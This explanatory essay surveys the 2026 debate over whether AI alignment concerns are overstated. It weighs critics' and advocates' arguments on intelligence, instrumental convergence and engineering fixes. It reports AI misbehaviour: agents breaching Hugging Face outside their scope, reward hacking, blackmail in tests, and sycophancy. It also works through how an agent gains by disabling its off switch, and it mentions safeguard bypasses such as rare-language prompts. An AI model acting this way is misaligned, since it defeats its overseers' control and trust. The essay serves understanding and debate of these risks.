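# Are AI alignment concerns overstated? The critics' arguments, the charge that critics serve their own interests, and the evidence

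## What alignment research is for and what the dispute is about

AI alignment means making an artificial intelligence system pursue the goals and keep to the limits that its developers and users intend. Alignment research is the technical work on how to do this and how to check that it has worked. Advocates of the field believe misaligned AI is a serious danger. Many of them see an existential risk, meaning that humanity could go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Critics believe this concern is overstated or the research is unnecessary, and both sides have also come to question each other's motives.

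Misalignment on a smaller scale already happens. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, classed this as a "misalignment incident". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes a message from one agent that noted the break-in was outside the intended scope but continued anyway, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

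A harmful result does not by itself prove misalignment. Großmann distinguishes between behaviour that departs from a target fixed in advance and behaviour that merely turns out badly. If "misaligned" covered everything that turns out badly, it would apply to an AI system that had invented the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2000, should Transformers do great damage decades later. The word would then describe any failure without helping to explain it. Alignment also differs from control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that strong enough safety measures might also keep a misaligned one under control.

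### Why developers cannot simply write the goals in

Developers choose a mathematical objective for a language model, typically predicting the next word of a text, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until the model scores well on that objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that this objective only partly matches the developers' aim of a product that gives accurate and helpful answers, so they train the model further to narrow the gap. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. But a high rating is also only a stand-in for accuracy and helpfulness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues,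 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that training a chatbot for its users' approval can teach it to pander to their opinions.

Identifying the goals of a finished model is no easier, because no parameter records what the system is for. Models spread information across many artificial neurons, so researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output, and the existing techniques for looking inside rest on large simplifying assumptions. Casper and colleagues concede that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. In practice, researchers therefore work on behaviour, and have to infer from tests how a model will behave everywhere else. That inference can fail in simple ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people have got past safeguards by writing in a language rare in the training data,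 or by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

### What alignment researchers do

Some alignment researchers try to state precisely what a system should do and find the gaps in that statement. In a case described by Casper and colleagues, an AI system looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored. Its reasoning included the phrase "let's hack", and its code passed the tests without solving the problems. Researchers call this reward hacking. Other researchers change what the model learns from. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's initial training data. The model was more than ten times better at resisting later attempts to teach it the material than models given safeguards after training. Such filtering guards against malicious users as much as against the model itself. It belongs to safety work in the wider sense, which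 includes alignment research as well as the testing, safeguards and release decisions meant to prevent harm.

Evaluators put a model into situations where it could misbehave and record what it does. When the safety lab Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo concluded that the results could not give reliable evidence of alignment. Interpretability researchers look inside the model. Building on 2023 work by Marks and Tegmark, they can sometimes find internal signals that suggest what a model treats as true or false. If those signals conflict with what the model tells the user, the fault looks like dishonesty rather than ignorance. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much these techniques add to simpler ones.

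Another branch, scalable oversight, concerns systems too capable for people to check unaided. One proposal is debate, in which strong systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can pick out the better case. It might not work for systems far beyond human ability, and when AI does the overseeing, someone still has to establish that the overseer is aligned. Control research assumes that a strong model may be untrustworthy and uses people and weaker, more trusted models to screen what it does.

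Even researchers in the field use "alignment" to mean different aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies one usage in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. Alignment research in this sense is close to ordinary product improvement, so critics who see no need for a separate field have a better case against it than against research on hidden goals.

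### The case for concern in three premises

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, sets out the usual argument for existential risk from AI before looking for holes in it. She drew her version from many conversations with people who worry about AI. It uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and it runs roughly as follows.

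1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If these systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they seek will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

One reason to expect goal-directed systems is commercial, since an owner can give such a system an objective instead of deciding every step. Training might also produce goal-directed systems unintentionally. A more theoretical argument is that a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent, and so becomes more goal-directed over time.

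The second premise rests on the difficulty of giving a system exactly the goals one wants, and on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Grace illustrates the resulting conflict with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two would still compete for energy if each project might fail for lack of it. On the third premise, AI systems could gain control quickly, through a cycle in which AI improves AI, or gradually, as they gather wealth and influence.

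The argument requires all of its premises to be true, including an unstated first one, that people will build superhuman systems. Modest doubts about each premise therefore add up. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 41 per cent for all four. At 50 per cent each, the result is about 6 per cent. This estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is called p(doom), and two people can differ widely on it without disagreeing sharply about any one premise.

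In 2022, Grace herself called existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she did not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. One of her objections to the argument as a whole is that if "corporation" replaces "AI system" throughout, much the same reasoning implies that corporations will ruin the future. Perhaps they will not, either because the people in them can rein them in or because they are not clever or coherent enough. In that case, anyone making the argument about AI has to state that difference and base the argument on it.

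Experiments have not settled the matter. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. Many of the findings that models had these properties came from artificial settings, and the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, well before the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

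Critics dispute different steps in the argument. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a post on the LessWrong forum, sorts their objections into five families with invented names.

| What they deny | Family | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| That superhuman AI is coming, at least soon | "Fizzlers" | Costs rise, training data run out and present methods reach a ceiling |
| Premise 1 or premise 2 | "Why-skeptics" | Builders will keep AI free of goals of its own, or safe goals are easy to instil |
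| Premise 3 | "How-skeptics" | Power does not come from intelligence alone, and people control the hardware |
| That premise 2 will still hold when it matters | "Solvabilists" | Researchers, perhaps with AI's help, will solve alignment in time |
| That the outcome would be bad | "Anthropociders" | A more capable successor to humanity would be progress |

The families have different implications for the research. A respondent to the expert survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) who wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all" has little reason to fund work on superhuman systems. A "Solvabilist" may want that work to continue because they expect it to solve the problem. A low estimate of the risk doesn't always reflect optimism. In a British poll that the *Taxonomy* cites, 61 per cent of the people who put the risk from AI below 1 per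 cent said this was because they expected civilisation to end before then.

### The dispute since September 2026

These arguments were years old before they drew wide public attention. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote on X that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, agreed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he added that the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Earlier resignations over similar fears, by William Saunders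 at OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic, had drawn far less attention. Coxon's post received more than 170 million views and led to appearances on CNN, CBS and Fox News. To explain the reaction, Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* points to a summer of news about companies struggling to control their agents, and to public anger over data centres. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives a similar explanation, adding that fear sells and that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal beforehand. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower, paced development, as GZERO Media reported.

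The reactions tended to conflate three claims: that the risk is small, that alignment research is unnecessary even if the risk is not small, and that public warnings do harm. Each claim needs different evidence. The size of the risk depends on what AI systems will be able and inclined to do. The need for research depends on what would happen without it, since ordinary engineering might be enough to remove a grave danger, or no research might be able to. The harm from warnings depends on how legislators, investors and the public respond to them. Research could be worthwhile even if the risk is small. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eighty million lives, and whether the research is worth its cost depends on how much it could reduce that chance.

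Großmann shows that a critic can object to the pursuit of alignment and still take AI's risks seriously. He calls the pursuit misguided because nobody can define the target once and for all or guarantee that a system will meet it, and because well-aligned systems may still do damage in combination. Yet he expects the risks that emerge from many interacting systems to become a major source of harm, and his paper is a public warning about them. He does not reject alignment entirely. He still counts it as an important form of risk control, so "insufficient" describes his view of the research better than "unnecessary".

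Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing. But he wants a debate about AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and thinks it is harmful to dismiss the subject because none has happened yet. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the difficulty of building AI that people can switch off supports fears of catastrophe, and offers its analysis as a guide for technical work on alignment. The GZERO Media commentary describes the rhetoric of AI leaders as exaggerated but still calls for an international body, modeled on a central bank, to govern AI. The objection in Prospect is that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, including job losses and the growing power of the AI industry. A critic can make that objection without claiming that alignment research is useless.

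### Two meanings of "misaligned"

Some advocates of alignment research call its critics misaligned. The term is easy to apply to people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) bases its definition of the AI problem on the principal-agent framework from economics, which describes what can go wrong when one party relies on another whose interests differ from its own. But the accusation can mean two things.

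The charge that critics serve their own interests may mean that their incentives diverge from the public interest. An AI company gains from an early release, while much of the harm from a bad one may fall on third parties, so its executives have something to gain from believing that the risk is small. The incentive objection is that what people stand to gain, rather than the evidence, explains their view of the risk. Critics make the same charge against those who warn of the risk. The *Taxonomy* lists the motives they allege: companies want hype, or rules that burden their smaller rivals, and alignment researchers want funding.

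The accusation may also mean that a critic's values differ from most people's. Someone who thinks AI ought to replace humanity can accept all of Grace's forecasts about what the systems will do and still oppose the research, because they welcome the result. In that case, the accusation gives no reason to distrust the critic's facts, and the dispute is over what would count as a catastrophe, which no experiment on an AI system can resolve. Such people exist, but the accusation does not fit most of the critics who spoke up in September 2026. Lambert and GZERO Media's commentator dispute the forecast of extinction, and neither suggests that extinction would be welcome.

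## The argument that AI will lack the power or the drive to be dangerous

An AI system could threaten humanity as a whole only if it had the ability to overpower people and a reason to try. Several prominent critics argue that AI will lack one or the other. The best-known recent version of this argument comes from Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had already expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

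On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander has put the probability that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until alignment looks solved, brings great prosperity, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate, calling it a spectator sport, and called most doom scenarios preposterous. Alexander soon answered the letter's arguments on his blog, and Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, responded at length on 23 November.

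### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI and ends in a superintelligence that knows everything. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. A chess program that beats every grandmaster cannot plan a holiday, and making it better at chess would not help. He adds that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment, so no system can reason its way to facts that nobody has measured. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) connects this view with Pinker's research on verb forms, which dealt with detailed computational mechanisms, and quotes his complaint about treating intelligence as "an undefined superpower". The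 computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that people a few centuries ago would have considered the ability to video call any of several billion people a superpower. He expected Pinker to answer that AI, like the telephone, would be just another tool.

Alexander thinks he can do without a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that the same process will produce better models, and that at some point they will pass human level. He supports this with evidence that different abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared component *g*. He also cites research that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in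 models' benchmark scores. Models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without specific training in those skills.

These results are strong evidence that "more intelligent" has a useful meaning for AI, but they do not show that intelligence is one thing inside a model. A model trained with more computing power is usually also trained on more text about almost every subject, which could make all its scores rise together even if separate mechanisms produced them. The remaining 20 per cent may also matter if it includes an ability needed for a takeover. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, suggests that arguments over *g* have primed people to think of intelligence as something real that lies on one scale across species and machines. His own doubts about catastrophe rest on the possibility of diminishing returns, where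 each further gain in intelligence brings less practical power than the last.

Alexander also offers an analogy with size. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, argues that machines can never be larger than humans because every object is big in some ways and small in others. A snake, for example, may be dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. Alexander accepts that today's AI is better than people at many things and worse at others, but he argues that if it keeps improving, it should eventually pass people even at what it does relatively badly.

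The analogy shows that a vague word can still apply clearly to extreme cases. Whether AI will become such a case depends on every relevant ability continuing to improve, and the analogy gives no reason to expect that. It also doesn't address Pinker's point about observation. A system could beat people on every test and still have to wait for a cell culture to grow. Such waits would slow the sudden, secret inventions that some scenarios depend on, but they would not stop a system that could run experiments or get people to run them.

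### The critics' record on capability forecasts

Alexander accuses Pinker of thinking, with each generation of models, that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent. He dates the first forecast to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, pointed out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and he says Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 got the trophy question right. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

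The 2023 remark is weaker than the forecast Alexander draws from it. Pinker had described the same sort of failure to the Harvard Gazette that February, as an example of what ChatGPT could not do at the time. Someone can also doubt exponential improvement and still expect a good deal of improvement. Aaronson (2022) also describes the 2022 exchange, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. He recalls that Pinker, Marcus and two others were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. This confirms which way Pinker leaned, but it is not a dated prediction that the blunders would last.

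Pinker has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and failed to foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products, according to *哈佛大学心理学家*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of the open letter. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, thinks events have proven many naysayers wrong about AI, though he has himself spent years debunking inflated claims about quantum computers and believes events have largely proven him right.

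This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently predicts that AI will not advance much beyond current models. It is much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would be hostile, because someone who misjudges what machines will be able to do may still be right about what they will be inclined to do. Advocates have also made forecasts that could prove wrong. Pinker points out that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year, with somewhat later medians. Its scenario puts the killing in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would be stronger evidence against the scenario's pace than against its ending.

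### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and formerly led AI research at Meta, argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He described them as a dead end in an interview with Fortune on 1 October 2026 and in a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris. He has argued for several years that a system must predict how its actions will affect the world in order to act sensibly, and that a model trained to predict text learns about those effects only indirectly.

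LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes alone, assuming the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. By that age, the child can clear a table and predict that a pushed cup will fall, which LeCun takes as evidence that text is the wrong source for such knowledge.

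He also argues that the longer a language model's answer is, the more likely it is to go wrong. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, independently of the others. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never is.

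The mathematics is right, but the assumption that every mistake is fatal no longer holds. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which its system reached with an average of three hours of high-end computing per question. Alexander adds that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Reasoning that long would be hopeless if mistakes simply accumulated, but models can notice an error and go back.

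LeCun's comparison with the child holds up better against this evidence. Mathematics is unusual in that a system can check a proof without touching anything, so success at it is little evidence that a system can learn to handle objects or run a laboratory. But even if he is right about language models, that would not mean AI will stay harmless, because he expects human-level AI to come from other designs, built around a model of the physical world. His argument is therefore about how and when human-level AI will arrive. If he is right, people have a reason to study the alignment of those other designs, and perhaps more years in which to do it.

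### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker and LeCun's other argument would apply even to a superhuman system. They argue that people seek dominance because they descend from animals that gained food and mates by it, whereas nobody bred AI systems to fight for rank. According to IT之家, Pinker writes in his letter that doom scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. Pinker had earlier ridiculed the idea of a tool with an "alpha-male lust for domination", according to readers who quote him in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*.

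LeCun likewise calls domination a product of evolution. He has pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and have little interest in ruling one another. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Loose language may make people more likely to confuse the two. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who says the field has been full of misleading human metaphors, such as "thinking" and "understanding", since its beginning.

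Advocates agree with much of this. The orthogonality thesis, one of their own starting points, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker concludes from this that a clever machine need not want power. Advocates add that it need not care about people either, and they also argue that it might seek power as a means to other goals.

### How instrumental convergence works

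That argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that it requires no malice.

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 documents to translate by Friday, and the agent always picks the action with the highest expected number of finished documents. There is a 10 per cent chance that staff will switch it off halfway through for unrelated reasons.

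1. If the agent leaves the off switch alone, the expected total is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 500 = 950 documents.
2. Disabling the switch takes as long as translating five documents. The agent then finishes 995.
3. Since 995 is more than 950, the agent disables the switch.
4. If the task is labelling X-rays or searching for prime numbers instead, the same reasoning applies. Disabling the switch pays whenever the chance of a shutdown, multiplied by the work it would destroy, is greater than the cost of disabling it. Here that is 0.1 × 500 = 50 documents against 5.
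5. Extra resources work in the same way. If there is any danger of missing the deadline, taking over an idle server raises the expected total, whatever the task.

The agent's goal does not refer to survival, power or the staff. The agent comes into conflict with the staff only because they might do something that lowers the total.

The result can change if the agent might get caught. Suppose that staff who detect the tampering cancel the whole job, so that no documents count. Once the chance of detection exceeds about 4.5 per cent, the expected total from tampering falls below 950 and the agent leaves the switch alone. Such an agent behaves well only until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly, much like the AI in *AI 2027*. The argument about drives is therefore connected to the argument about power. A weak system would behave well if Pinker were right, but it would also do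 so if it had good reason to wait.

A counting argument extends the example to goals in general. Suppose a system can reach one final outcome if it is switched off and three others if it stays on. If goals rank these four outcomes at random, each outcome is equally likely to come top, so three quarters of possible goals favour staying on. If the system can reach 99 outcomes by staying on, the share rises to 99 per cent. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

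### From "useful for most goals" to "learned in training"

The counting argument assumes that goals are drawn at random from all possible goals and that the system pursues its goal optimally. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well on the tasks developers set, which neither picks goals at random nor makes the system an optimal planner. If those tasks are short and contain no off switch, training never rewards tampering with one. An ideal planner would tamper with its off switch for most goals, but a trained model may be nothing like an ideal planner. It may have picked up a large collection of habits, many copied from people who leave off switches alone.

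Advocates can answer that training teaches general skills as well as particular actions. A model that has learned to get around missing files, broken software and refused permissions on thousands of long tasks may come to treat an off switch or a security barrier as another obstacle to remove. Whether training has this effect is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with how developers train each model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 fit the advocates' account better. Singal writes that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found ways to communicate and coordinate, and also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. They went outside their limits to complete a task, and they needed neither an evolved urge nor an order to do so. The incident does not show that they valued staying switched on, or that they would have sought power their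 task did not require.

The size of the goal also matters, because the translation agent has nothing left to protect once it has finished the last document. LeCun made this point in a public exchange in 2019 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had argued that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that the reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that designers can add terms to the objective that penalise harmful behaviour. A penalty worth more than 45 documents would make the translation agent leave the switch alone. But the penalty would also have to cover every other way of avoiding a shutdown, such as copying the program to another machine, and whether designers can do that is an engineering question.

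Even a system that seeks some resources may have no reason to seek all of them. An idle server could help a translation system, but seizing the power grid would take far more effort than it could save. A system that commits small violations would have reason to seek world domination only if it had an open-ended goal that always benefits from more resources, or if it were so capable that taking control required almost no effort. The first condition is not far-fetched, since many people would like an AI to pursue open-ended goals such as making money or advancing science. The second depends on how powerful AI can become, which is also disputed.

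Some doubt that goals and abilities will be as separate in practice as in theory. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book of the same name, Aaronson is unsure how far the orthogonality thesis will hold for real systems. If a model learns its abilities from human writing, it may learn human values too. This objection is more promising than Pinker's because it gives a reason to expect good goals, whereas the absence of an evolved drive removes only one source of bad ones. The LessWrong readers who quoted Pinker's phrase complained that he had debated the subject for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. One of them asked in reply whether the concept was central to AI in general or only to LessWrong's version of it.

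### What the systems of late 2026 can do, and what they would still need

By late 2026 AI systems could solve research problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve. As Singal describes, a large and growing share of programmers had stopped writing code and instead supervised agents that wrote it for them. Those agents could create further agents to help. OpenAI did not learn of the July break-in until Hugging Face told the company. This casts doubt on the Los Angeles Times' assurance that the systems are "still under their handlers' control", although the column also blames the handlers for encouraging the behaviour and looking away.

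These abilities are evidence against the claim that language models had nearly reached their limit, and they make serious harm through computer networks plausible without any new breakthrough. They do not show that an AI system could defeat humanity. Marcus makes this point in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), his response to the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", and he says that superintelligence does not exist yet, though it presumably will. Even if machines had both the motive and superintelligence, he argues, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He has never seen an advocate of that view do so with any sophistication, and he thinks such advocates know nothing about how wars work.

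In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a specialist in the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues studied three possible methods of causing human extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction, but found that an actor set on causing it would have to overcome significant constraints. All three methods also require human action, according to the Los Angeles Times. Vermeer calls predictions of extinction prophecies, because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. In a 2023 message published by Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker similarly criticised chains of abstract reasoning that add one dubious assumption after another.

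The usual reply is that nobody has to know how a stronger opponent will win. A novice cannot predict a chess program's moves, but can safely predict that he will lose to it. Adding detail to a scenario makes that scenario less likely, but not the general outcome, since a capable system could choose among many methods. The comparison has limits, because both chess players see the whole board and neither needs factories or test results. War involves hidden information, slow supply lines and equipment that fails, and Pinker's argument about experiment is strongest here. A weapon meant to infect almost everyone unnoticed would probably need testing, which takes time and might attract attention. How much safety this provides depends on how many laboratories, factories and willing human helpers an AI system could use, all of which people can change.

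Extinction would also be harder to bring about than world domination. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, observes that advocates widely expect a superintelligence to be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree about whether this would mean extinction. A permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived. Marcus's question about how every last person would die, and Vermeer's findings about the difficulty of killing everyone, have little bearing on that possibility.

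Neither Marcus nor Pinker treats AI as safe. Marcus's advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." According to IT之家, Pinker takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints, and he wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control. Pinker's argument about drives doesn't rule out the last of these risks, because an unconstrained agent can do great damage without any wish to dominate. He and Alexander disagree about how bad things could get and whether ordinary safety engineering is enough to prevent it.

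## The argument that ordinary engineering is enough to align AI

A system that could do great harm may still be safe if its developers can train it to behave well and repair it when it doesn't. Cars and aeroplanes became safer this way, as engineers watched each version fail and changed the next. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the same process already works for AI and will continue to work. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs and so has a financial interest in rapid AI progress. Their essay responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they accuse of making claims no observation could refute. Their technical argument, which does not depend on that accusation, is that training gives developers close control over what a model becomes, that the faults models have shown so far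 resemble human ones, and that capability grows through stages at which developers can find and fix faults.

### Evolution and gradient descent

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, yet it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. Nobody could have predicted this from the selection rule alone. In the same way, a company may reward a model for being helpful and end up with a system that wants something strange, and nobody would see this until the system had the power to get it.

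Barnett and his co-authors reply that the two processes act on different things. Developers train a model by gradient descent. A loss function *L* measures how bad the model's output is on a training example, and the procedure works out, for each parameter *θ<sub>i</sub>*, how *L* would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

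*θ<sub>i</sub>* ← *θ<sub>i</sub>* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*θ<sub>i</sub>*

where *η* sets the size of the step. Evolution has no such access to a brain. It can change only the genome, which holds about three billion base pairs, or some 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. Most of what those connections store comes from experience. Evolution therefore resembles someone who designs a learning procedure and then leaves it to run. It is no surprise if the result has quirks that the designer did not foresee, and this says little about what happens when a developer trains the network directly.

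Barnett and colleagues think learning within a lifetime is the better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too. The example supports their view more for beliefs than for behavior. Bankers in medieval Florence knew that the Church forbade usury, but some wrote their loans as currency exchanges.

The contrast with evolution is real and greatly weakens the ice-cream analogy. But being able to adjust every parameter does not give developers control over every goal, because the loss depends only on the model's outputs on the training examples. Suppose a coding model could learn either of two rules: write the program the user wants, or write whatever passes the tests. It trains on a million tasks. In 999,000 of them, only the program the user wants will pass, so both rules score the same. In the other 1,000, the tests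 are faulty and a cheat also passes, sometimes when an honest attempt fails. Gradient descent will then push the model towards passing the tests, however many parameters it can adjust. If the developers repair all 1,000 faulty tests, the two rules score the same on every task, and the loss does not favour the one they intended. Adding a trillion parameters would let the model follow either rule more exactly, but the rules would still score the same.

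Training can favour one rule over another even when both achieve the same loss. Astronomically many functions fit any given set of data but behave absurdly elsewhere, yet neural networks usually generalise sensibly because training finds some solutions much more readily than others. Anyone who expects training to find a bad rule therefore has to explain why that rule would be easier to learn. The usual answer is that training corrects a model's false beliefs about the world because they produce wrong predictions, whereas a model with the wrong goal may behave exactly right for as long as training lasts.

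This objection to the essay does not depend on how fast capability grows, since slow and fast developers face the same tie between the two rules, but speed does affect how much the tie matters. If models improve gradually, the two rules will first produce different behavior in minor cases that users encounter, and developers can add those cases to the next round of training.

### Whether the failures look human

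In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour that they think fits a theory of "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in a test, and several models chose to let a person die in an invented scenario. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated at coding tasks. Grok praised Hitler, ChatGPT began flattering users after an update, and chatbots have drawn users into delusions. Barnett and his co-authors reply that none of this is alien, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that models have become much more obedient since GPT-1 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

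Later work at Anthropic supports part of this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test story when the AI in it was not named Claude. They think the model treats such a test as the opening of a drama and continues it as human writers would, with an AI that turns on its owners. On this account, the fault comes from human writing, including science fiction about machines.

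One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues pointed out that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because people have selfish aims that others don't share. The essay's answer is that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, so they should accept AI that is morally similar to such humans. That is a fair point against those two writers, but it won't persuade someone who would refuse to give any single person, however ordinary, that much power. Whether developers can see a fault and train it away matters more for safety than whether the fault resembles a human one.

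### The argument from one critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that repair will fail when it is most needed. An AI system is at first too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals, but past a certain point it could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it on the first attempt.

Barnett and his co-authors see no reason to expect so sharp a division. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot conquer the world. They argue that AI systems will also spend time in that middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and that people will learn from what the systems do there. Several alignment researchers have reached a similar view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI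 safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work. He expects no single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a great deal of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been smooth. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

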